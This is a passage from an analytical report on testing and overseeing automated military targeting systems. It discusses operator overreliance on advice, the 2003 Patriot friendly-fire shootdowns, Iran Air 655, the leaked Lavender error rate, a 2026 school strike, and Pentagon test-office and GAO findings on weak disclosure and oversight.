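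*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how future officers respond to advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft in a series of pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

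The paper's summary tables show that cadets changed their answer in 14% of cases where they received advice, compared with 23% for the public. The text gives lower rates, 6.5% and 11.6%, but in both sets of figures the cadets changed their answer much less often. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, possibly because of their training.

A lower rate of changed answers is only weak evidence for this. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so part of the difference in changed answers may reflect skill at the task. The cadets also took the test three years later, when people knew more about AI, and no lives depended on the answers.

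In the experiment, the cadets changed their answers about equally often for the AI (6.5%) and the human analyst (6.1%). The adviser's supposed record mattered more. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The researchers had set the correctness of the advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more reliable. In service, relying more on a thoroughly tested adviser would be sensible if the description were accurate, but an exaggerated test report could weaken human checks on the machine as well as hide its faults.

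Accurate machines can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In the veto example, suppose engineers reduce the machine's rate of false identifications from 5% to 2%, and the person then trusts it enough to stop checking. The team's rate rises eightfold, from 0.25% to 2%.

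Testers therefore have to measure how the operator and machine perform together as well as separately. They can mix recommendations they know to be wrong in with the real ones and count how many the operator accepts. They should also include correct recommendations that look doubtful, because otherwise an operator who rejects everything would get a perfect score. How well operators know the machine can also affect the results. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) examines this in a surveillance game in which one group reads a description of an AI agent beforehand, another practises with it, and a control group does neither.

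Such tests should reproduce the pace of real work. A senior American targeting officer told Bloomberg that Maven let him approve as many as 80 targets an hour, up from 30 without it, and described the process as "Accept. Accept. Accept." That leaves him 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. This does not prove that he accepts wrong targets, since the machine may have done work that he used to do. But GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven's capacity has since grown from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an account that operators in Ukraine may have only two to five seconds between identifying a target and attacking it. A human veto tested at 45 seconds per target could be almost useless at that speed.

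## What combat use of automated weapons and targeting systems shows

Combat tests a weapon and its crew together, against a real enemy and around civilians, but nobody controls the conditions or counts all the results. Air defence has the longest record. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx among systems that have been able to select and attack targets on their own, under defined conditions, for decades. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and the inquiries explain in unusual detail how software faults and crew mistakes combined. Much less is known about more recent cases, which mostly involve software that suggests targets to people.

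### How errors come to light

An armed force soon notices when it has shot down its own aircraft, and investigators can question both sides. After a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet, the inquiry had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Some missed targets are just as obvious. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that a timing error had built up while the computer ran for a long time without a restart.

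Official inquiries can be slow and incomplete. The US military took more than 20 months to release its report on the American jet that Patriot shot down in 2003, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. In 2023, a strike killed a civilian whom US forces had mistaken for an Al Qaeda target. Investigators interviewed more than 40 witnesses, but CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, kept many of the findings classified.

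Without an inquiry, the public depends on leaks, wreckage and casualty reports. Reporters and aid organisations helped expose the Kunduz and Kabul strikes, in which people chose the targets. Wreckage may identify the missile, but it rarely shows whether a person or a program chose the target, because an attack drone usually destroys its own computer when it hits.

### Patriot in 2003

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each attack. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, as the Army psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The mode therefore determines whether Patriot is a semi-autonomous weapon or an operator-supervised autonomous one.

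#### The Tornado

On March 23, 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot air defense battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew thought a missile was heading for them and fired, killing both airmen on the jet.

Several safeguards had failed. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a landing jet could meet them. The British inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The inquiry thought the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not send a second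 kind of IFF query because it did not have the codes loaded.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other air traffic. The British report calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely apart from its headquarters, but the crew launched the missile themselves.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a figure of less than ten seconds. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Although this was a false engagement, the American inquiry found that the crew had followed its rules of engagement and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says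 Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

#### The F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, but nobody was hurt. On April 2, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

This time the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks", according to *Machine Failing*. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so they could check again before any attack, but they had left the system in automatic mode. When the false missile appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, according to Hawley, but in automatic mode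 the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 CNA study with a different account, in which Patriot recommended firing and an operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The public accounts do not establish which version is correct. If Hawley is right, an autonomous weapon made a false engagement that no person had intended, whereas in CNA's account a person approved the attack but added almost nothing to the machine's judgement.

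#### Why the crews trusted the system

The Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War very confident in Patriot. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft while the system was in automatic mode, but no shootdowns. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question", according to Hawley. Training was mostly routine drills, and the Army often gave inexperienced people key positions in the control stations. The Army's own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

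The board also recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order before the F/A-18 was shot down, because he had not stopped the attack after the launch. Hawley considered this unfair. The crews had done what the Army taught them to do, and telling people to supervise a machine is of little use if they have never learned when it is likely to be wrong.

#### Four different error rates

The 2003 Iraq war is one of the few cases where outsiders can calculate even a rough error rate for an automated weapon. The rate depends on the denominator. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* adds the F-16 incident, making three of 12 that involved friendly aircraft, although Patriot did not fire in that case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, gives another possible denominator,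 the number of coalition flights.

| What someone might ask | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft? | 2 of 11 engagements | 18% |
| How many incidents involved friendly forces, including the F-16? | 3 of 12 incidents | 25% |
| How many missiles threatening defended areas did Patriot engage? | 9 of 9 missiles | 100% |
| How often did Patriot shoot down an aircraft on a coalition flight? | 2 of 41,000 flights | 0.005% |

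The 18% and the 0.005% describe the same two errors. There were more than 4,500 coalition flights for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged, so even a tiny error rate per flight made a large share of its engagements false. In those conditions, keeping false engagements to 1% of the total would have meant shooting down only about one aircraft in 450,000 flights.

None of these figures precisely measures the system's reliability. Even if the 11 engagements were independent, the true share of false engagements could be anywhere from 2% to 52%. Many of the 41,000 flights may never have come within range of a Patriot battery, while others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimates that the batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, but nobody has published how often the software misclassified one and the crew held fire.

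Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* gives a partial count of decisions not to fire at the enemy, citing a military spokesperson who said that Patriot crews had let six other Iraqi missiles go because of where they were likely to land. Counting those six as missed targets would make Patriot look worse than it was. A count of the times crews held fire on false alarms would be more useful, because it would show how often they caught the software's mistakes.

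#### What earlier tests had found

Tests had revealed many of the faults. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. The Defense Science Board found that the main identification friend or foe (IFF) system "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

The Army assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes, so it did not treat these results as a forecast of friendly fire. According to Hawley, testers never checked this assumption. They treated crew performance as secondary and relied heavily on questionnaires, although operators new to a system may not know what they have overlooked. When tests did reveal human errors, officials often blamed training and said they would deal with the problems later, but most were never addressed.

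The war also differed from the one Patriot's designers had prepared for. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, when a slow decision can be fatal and most fast objects are hostile. In Iraq, Patriot crews faced a few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Patriot could have scored very well in a test with many missiles and few friendly aircraft, but that score would have been little help in predicting its performance in Iraq.

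After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. The units didn't fire again in that war, but they also had no more missiles to shoot at, so the record doesn't show whether tighter human control would have reduced errors without letting missiles through.

The Army later revised the software and added more oversight. But in a 2006 test of the new version, simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The test crews were also inadequately trained, which made the results harder to interpret. In 2017 he wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

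According to Brookings, Army guidance now allows Patriot crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, but crews typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This rule protects an aircraft only if the system classifies it as one. In 2003, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and Patriot fired at the F/A-18 because of a false ballistic missile track.

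### Iran Air 655

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after misreading correct data from the ship's automated system. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran also used for military aircraft. The crew identified the plane as an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain ordered an attack that killed all 290 people aboard.

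The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed. But in roughly the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a crew member told him it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. It also noted that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, so people had to. Aegis could automate much of an engagement, but in this case a person decided to fire.

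The F-14 identification may have come from the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had pointed the IFF equipment at the airport, and it did not automatically follow the airliner after take-off.

The altitude error is harder to explain. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. *Machine Failing* puts more blame on the design. Aegis displayed altitude but did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings from different moments during the battle. An engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this.

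Another possibility is that Aegis changed the airliner's track number without alerting the crew and gave the old number to an American aircraft landing on a distant carrier. A crew member who asked for the altitude under the old number would have received the American aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. If so, describing the accident as purely human error is misleading.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the investigation, doubted that better altitude information would have changed the captain's decision, because the airliner was still approaching, had not answered warnings and was low enough to attack. He nevertheless recommended that the Navy consider displaying whether a contact was ascending or descending.

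As with Patriot, the tests had been unrealistic. US government auditors, who interviewed officials before the shootdown and published their report three weeks after it, found that Aegis crews could guess the direction and timing of simulated attacks, partly because other aircraft left the area shortly before each one. Such tests could show that the radar tracked aircraft accurately, but not how well a surprised crew would use the information.

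An inquiry's scope also affects which errors it finds. *Machine Failing* notes that the official report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Someone who used such reports to classify accidents by cause would probably count too many operator errors and too few design errors.

### Lavender's 10% error rate

The most widely quoted error rate for military AI comes from a leak reported in *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. The article cites Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with a program of that name in Gaza. The program uses surveillance data to estimate how likely a person is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

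About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the program. The 10% error rate is therefore the share of marked people whom the staff judged to be wrongly marked. In target recognition terms, Lavender had a precision of about 90%.

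If the sample contained 300 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 14%. Deciding who counted as a militant is a bigger problem than sampling error. One source told Abraham that the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the program then marked police officers and civil defence workers. A checker using the same broad definition would have counted some of these identifications as correct. The checkers may also have relied on the same intelligence as the program and could then have repeated its mistakes.

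Applying the 10% to all 37,000 people gives 3,700 wrongly marked, but this assumes that the threshold and the definition stayed the same, which the sources dispute. As a share of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents, 3,700 errors would be a false positive rate of less than 0.2%. The sample can't be used to estimate recall, because the staff checked only people whom Lavender had marked and not the militants it had missed.

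#### From a name to an attack

Lavender nominated people as targets, and humans then decided whether to attack them, found them and dropped the bombs. So the 10% figure, even if correct, is not a rate of false engagement, and Lavender was not an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

Later steps could remove some errors and add others. An officer quoted by Common Dreams said he was only a "stamp of approval" and checked little more than whether the target was a man. That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. The same source said most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones that a suspect had given to a relative or a stranger, who then became the target. Strikes on homes also killed relatives and neighbours whom the program had never marked, and the 10% figure does not include them.

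The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement carried by KTVZ, it said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed. Later reporting in the NZ Herald describes a program that scores, as a percentage, how likely each person is to belong to a militant group, which is hard to reconcile with the military's statement. According to the same article, an analyst vets recommendations before a senior officer adds them to the target list. How carefully analysts vetted them, and how this varied between units, remains unconfirmed.

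The sample also lacks a human baseline. Nobody has published the share of wrong names on lists that analysts compiled without Lavender, so we cannot tell from the 10% figure whether the program made more or fewer mistakes than people. Lavender clearly made it possible to nominate many more people. A program that halves the error rate but nominates ten times as many people will put five times as many wrong names on the list.

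### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In the most serious recent case, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' school and its grounds in the town of Minab on February 28, 2026, during the Iran war, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Investigators in an internal Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline overstates the role of AI, which was only one of four contributing factors.

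A Tomahawk normally flies to a target that people have set, so the missile strike on the school was an error in selecting and checking the target, not a false engagement by an autonomous weapon. The AI's contribution is still unconfirmed. It may have suggested the school as a target, failed to flag that the data were old, or sped up the work so much that people checked less. Testers would need a different test for each of these faults.

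The inquiry has not publicly settled the question. It began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers were demanding its findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Bloomberg's September account still relied on an unreleased review. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that CENTCOM has meanwhile tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The AI could help if it compares targets with newer images or independent records, but it will probably repeat the error if it uses the same outdated database.

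In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer described the school strike as an example of a familiar danger in semi-autonomous warfare. His experience is relevant to how people supervise machines, but it is not evidence of what happened in the American targeting process.

Friendly fire also brought down a jet in Kuwait in 2026, without any deaths. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* uses the case to warn about automation. The warning may be right, but the incident supports it only if software misidentified the jet or influenced the decision to fire, which is unconfirmed. The same uncertainty arises with older systems. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, as Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire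 shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The loss of the aircraft did not in itself show whether the crew or the equipment was at fault.

Ukraine and Russia use far more drones with machine guidance than any earlier army did, but neither appears to have published an inquiry into a false engagement by an autonomous drone. The lack of published inquiries is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because investigators often cannot reach the site, the drone's computer may not survive, and a burnt-out civilian car looks much the same whether a pilot or a program selected it. Reported hit rates do not show how often these errors happen, because they include hits on the wrong targets.

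### Why incidents do not add up to an error rate

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a type of failure can happen. The F/A-18 case showed that a ghost track could lead Patriot to attack a real aircraft. Testers can now recreate those conditions with overlapping radars, launchers on standby and an order to make them ready, then vary one condition at a time to learn which safeguard would have stopped the attack. They can do this without estimating how often the failure occurs in war.

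Comparing weapons by their known incidents is unreliable, because some errors are easier to discover than others. Suppose two types of drone each carry out 1,000 attacks and make 20 false engagements. The first fights near a city with many reporters, and 15 of its errors are discovered, compared with only three for the second, which fights in remote mountains. Error rates calculated from the public record would be 1.5% and 0.3%, although the true rate for both is 2%. Friendly fire is also more likely to be discovered than the killing of a civilian, because an air force will look for a missing pilot, while a farmer's death may never be investigated.

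A weapon can also have few recorded errors because it has rarely faced the conditions in which it fails. Scharre warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that, because copies of a weapon share its faults, a long period without incidents may end in many errors at once.

To calculate an error rate from combat, armed forces would have to record every object the system classified, including those it did not attack, and later find out what a random sample of those objects actually were. A Patriot battery could store much of this information, but a one-way drone is destroyed in its attack and would have to transmit the data before impact, which jamming may prevent.

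## What governments publish about test results and what auditors found

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, publishes an annual report of more than 370 pages. For several weapons that find their own targets, the report describes the trials but gives no figure for how often the weapon chose the wrong target. Some of the missing figures are probably classified, and others may not exist because the tests were too small or never took place. DOT&E is responsible for noticing such gaps, but it has lost many of its civilian staff.

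### From the test range to the public

One of the armed services usually runs an operational test under a plan approved by the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), often with DOT&E staff watching. DOT&E evaluates the data and reports to the services, the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Many of these reports are classified. The public gets a summary, most recently in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), which covers the year to September 2025.

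The test team can record what happened in every trial and under what conditions, but DOT&E's evaluation condenses this into a few judgements, such as whether a system is "operationally effective", meaning roughly that it can carry out its missions. In the 2025 fiscal year DOT&E rated four of 11 systems (36%) as effective, compared with 53% of 167 systems over the previous nine years. The drop may be due to chance, since four out of 11 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 11% to 69%.

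These ratings provide little information about false engagements. DOT&E attributes the poor ratings to systems failing to complete a main mission, being unreliable, or performing badly against their intended targets in some conditions. A weapon that destroys every tank it is sent to find but also destroys a few tractors might still do well by those criteria.

Commanders may also receive a weapon before its evaluation is finished. The Navy fielded version 1.1 of its Long Range Anti-Ship Missile in November 2023 but did not begin collecting data for the initial operational test until July 2024. DOT&E had written a classified interim report, but the first crews received the missile without results from the operational test.

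Even a finished evaluation may be based on weak tests. DOT&E judged the testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. Reasons for the lower ratings included too little data, unrealistic ranges and tested equipment that differed from what the troops would receive.

### Four weapons in the annual report

The table shows what the annual report discloses about four weapons with some ability to find or engage targets by themselves.

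| Weapon | Tests described | Limits of the tests | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Range Anti-Ship Missile | Seven missiles fired together at a moving target at sea | Mild weather and threat conditions so far | None yet, classified report planned |
| StormBreaker glide bomb | Two final Navy trials against moving targets at sea | Shorter range than the program requires | One success in two |
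| Indirect Fire Protection Capability, an air defence launcher | Two live missile flights | No flight against several targets at once | Defeated some of the intended threats |
| Air Launched Effects, a family of small drones | None, as the Army cancelled its demonstration | – | None |

None of these four entries gives a rate of false engagement or the number of non-targets present. The anti-ship missile flies to a point by satellite navigation and then uses its own sensors to locate and identify the target. Its entry records that seven missiles flew, but not how many hit or whether there were other ships nearby that they could have hit by mistake.

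The StormBreaker entry is the most open, listing failed attempts as well as completed ones and giving a cause for each delay. But one success in two trials is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 99%, and the entry gives no reason for the failure in the other trial. The bomb may have missed, lost its data link or followed the wrong boat, and each would pose a different risk to people near the target.

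For the air defence launcher, the Army had planned to supplement the live flights with many simulated engagements. The software simulating the interceptor's flight had not been accredited, and it failed to produce a flight for most of the engagements the soldiers ordered. DOT&E discarded those results and had only two live flights from which to judge effectiveness. The Army still sent prototypes to South Korea in fiscal year 2025.

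The drones have the most autonomy of the four. According to DOT&E, they can work as a swarm, reassign tasks when one is lost, and carry out missions "without requiring direct intervention" from an operator. The Army eventually wants them to deliver lethal attacks, but the first prototypes carried only decoy and reconnaissance equipment. The Army cancelled a demonstration planned for mid-2024 because the technology was immature. In July 2025 the programme moved to a fast-track route for urgent needs, and DOT&E stopped overseeing it.

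The Air Force's uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft are on DOT&E's oversight list but have no entry of their own.

### What a useful report would contain

A commander deciding whether to use the tank-hunting drone from earlier sections needs to know both error rates, how many trials they are based on and the test conditions. In the invented example below, each trial is a separate pass over one vehicle, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

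| Test cell | Tanks missed | Non-targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Open desert, clear day | 10 of 200: 5% (2–9%) | 0 of 300: 0% (0–1.2%) |
| Farmland, clear day | 12 of 100: 12% (6–20%) | 6 of 300: 2% (0.7–4.3%) |
| Farmland, fog | 14 of 40: 35% (21–52%) | 3 of 60: 5% (1–14%) |
| Edge of a town | Not tested | Not tested |

Notes to the table should give the software version, a description of the non-targets and how often a safety operator stopped an attack. They should also separate live trials from simulated ones. With that information, a commander could reasonably use the drone in the desert, hesitate over farmland and refuse to send it near a town.

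Suppose the test team summarises the table for headquarters. The drone attacked 304 of 340 tanks and nine of 660 non-targets, so the summary might read "89% of targets engaged, 1.4% false engagements". Both figures are correct, but they don't show how the drone performed in fog or that it wasn't tested in a town. The next summary, for legislators, might describe the drone as "operationally effective in most conditions". The public may learn only that the Army completed the test and that the results are in a classified report.

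The row for the town is the easiest to leave out because it contains no data to summarise, but it may be the most important for civilians. If a report listed only completed tests, readers could not tell that anything was missing.

### Cuts at the test office

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions" and reduce its civilian workforce. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

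The office lost many civilian posts, including some held by staff who assess individual weapons, and had 173 programmes to oversee in 2025. The remaining assessors told GAO's auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. GAO concluded that the assessors had taken on more work than they could handle.

DOT&E also took programmes off its oversight list in 2025. GAO mentions several factors behind the shorter list, and DOT&E reports that it merged some entries and kept others under live-fire oversight only. Some programmes had finished their tests, so staff cuts do not explain every removal.

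Staff also told GAO that the loss of expertise raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". If an analyst finds that a drone attacks tractors in fog and classifies the result, a commander with the right clearance can still read it, but if nobody has time to examine the fog trials, even that commander will have no record of the problem.

Other changes made DOT&E's work harder. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, because a contractor manages the repository DOT&E relies on. The office also lost some of the secure workspace its staff need to handle classified information.

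Fast-track programmes are a particular gap in oversight. The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" lets the services build prototypes and field equipment faster than the standard process does. GAO describes this as a growing area and found that the staff cuts limit how closely DOT&E can oversee it. Some DOT&E staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests, though GAO did not report finding that any service had done so. The small drones show that a change of route can end DOT&E's oversight. The Army said it made the change so that it could issue and improve the drones in step with the technology and its troops' needs.

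The Pentagon argued that the cuts would remove duplicated work and functions the law did not require. GAO found some support for this, since the reorganisation streamlined some processes. The department made only technical comments on a draft of the review. DOT&E was still analysing its workload in June 2026, after Congress had asked about it.

GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes, and whether DOT&E's director has enough authority over staffing. Requiring oversight would achieve little without the staff to do it. In its annual report, DOT&E asks for more people with skills in software and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI systems, and for better simulated ranges for testing autonomous systems.

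### A survey of ten AI projects

GAO's second review of 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, was published in October and looked at AI more broadly. It reports that the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and that officials thought the true number was probably higher. The auditors asked ten parts of the department about one project each. The projects included automatic target recognition, surveillance tools and decision-making tools, so the results do not all concern weapons.

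NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, six priorities from 2021 that include oversight, testing and monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it was fielded.

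The six teams that had identified risks may be the least worrying part of this, since project teams are supposed to look for risks. The four that had identified none may have looked less hard or been at too early a stage. A mismatch with the tenets is also hard to interpret. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR. Whether a project cites all six or ignores them also doesn't show whether it has set a strict limit on false engagements.

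The answers about monitoring are more troubling for weapons, because test scores go out of date as the enemy and the terrain change, and detecting this requires continued data collection. An official who does not know whether that data will be collected may be working on a project with no plan or budget for it.

The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from June to August 2025, and GAO cautioned that the findings can't be generalised to the whole department. Even if the ten projects had been a random sample, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share from 7% to 65%. The answers also concern how teams manage their projects, not how often any of the systems identifies a target correctly.

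The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help these teams, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). A council for resolving department-wide problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, according to EconoTimes, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026. In August 2025 the department moved its chief AI office, which had reported to the Deputy Secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering. That may bring the office closer to the engineers, but it puts AI oversight under an official whose main job is to develop new technology.

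GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a clear role and meeting schedule, and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had not made the changes by October 22.

### How much has to be secret

Armed forces have a good reason to keep part of the specimen table secret. An enemy that learns the drone misses 35% of tanks in fog will move its tanks in fog. The false-engagement column is less useful to the enemy, but it still shows which decoys might draw fire away from real tanks. The case for secrecy is strongest for the results in each test cell and weakest for the number of trials and the overall limit the weapon had to meet.

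A government can publish less than the full table. Suppose the army approves the drone only for clear days in desert and farmland, where the upper ends of the intervals for non-targets are 1.2% and 4.3%. It could then publish the total number of trials and state that the tests support a false engagement rate below 5% per non-target in each approved set of conditions, without listing the conditions. Auditors with security clearance could check the announcement against the full table and tell legislators whether it was true.

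The Pentagon already publishes some exact results. The annual report repeats a statement by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that all 14 large GPS-guided bombs dropped in a June 2025 strike guided accurately and worked as intended. These bombs do not choose their own targets, and 14 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of 19%. But if this result is safe to publish, it is hard to argue that every count of hits and misses must be secret. Officials who decide case by case what to publish are also tempted to release good results and withhold bad ones.

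Other countries' disclosures vary as well. Britain's 2004 report on the loss of the Tornado disclosed faults in Patriot's software while the system was still in service. But the report came after two airmen had died, and an accident report explains one error without giving a rate. For Israel's Lavender program, the public has no official account of the check behind the leaked 10% error rate, so outsiders can't confirm or correct the figure.

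### Speed against scrutiny

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritises speed. According to GAO, the strategy sets new timelines for AI development, calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing and requires the department to measure how new AI affects its missions. If officials measure only how many more targets a unit can process, a system that doubles the number of attacks without changing the error rate will look like a success, even though it also doubles the number of false engagements.

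In a speech the same month, Hegseth said the danger of moving too slowly would "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", NPR reported. He has a point about delay, because soldiers have to fight with worse weapons while they wait for better ones, and the results of a two-year test may be out of date if the enemy has changed tactics.

Weapons testing can be slow for reasons other than oversight. The Navy needed nine attempts over about 17 months to complete two StormBreaker trials. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, bad weather stopped several attempts. Others failed because a bomb did not release, a weapon malfunctioned, or crews could not load the right encryption keys. One attempt would also have lacked clearance from the civil aviation authority. DOT&E is not a neutral source on whether it causes delays, but a smaller test office would not have prevented the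 bad weather or the problems with encryption keys. More range time and spare weapons might have helped.

DOT&E wants to save time by combining the manufacturer's tests, developmental tests and operational tests, which the Pentagon has traditionally run separately. This could provide more data for the same money, but it also means relying more on trials run by a company that wants to sell the weapon, often in favorable conditions. Independent specialists then have to check which trials are realistic enough to count, and the office has been losing such specialists.

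Task-based certification, which limits approval to what testers have tried, is another way to get a weapon into service sooner. The 300 desert trials without a false engagement in the specimen table might be enough to give the drone to a unit in the desert while testers collect more data in fog and begin trials near the town.

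## Should a machine have to beat human operators?

Suppose tests show that the tank-hunting drone attacks the wrong thing less often than human operators do. Whether an army may then use it is partly a moral and legal question. Beating human operators might be required before an army may use a machine, enough to justify using it, enough to make using it obligatory, or irrelevant.

| Claim about beating operators | If the drone errs more often than they do | If the drone errs less often |
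|---|---|---|
| It is necessary | The army may not use the drone | The army may use it if it meets any other conditions |
| It is sufficient | The claim leaves the question open | The army may use the drone |
| It makes use obligatory | The claim leaves the question open | The army must use the drone instead of operators |
| It is irrelevant | Something else decides | Something else decides |

An argument for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, drivers have to pass an eyesight test, but passing it is not enough to entitle them to drive.

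### The Pentagon's human performance standards

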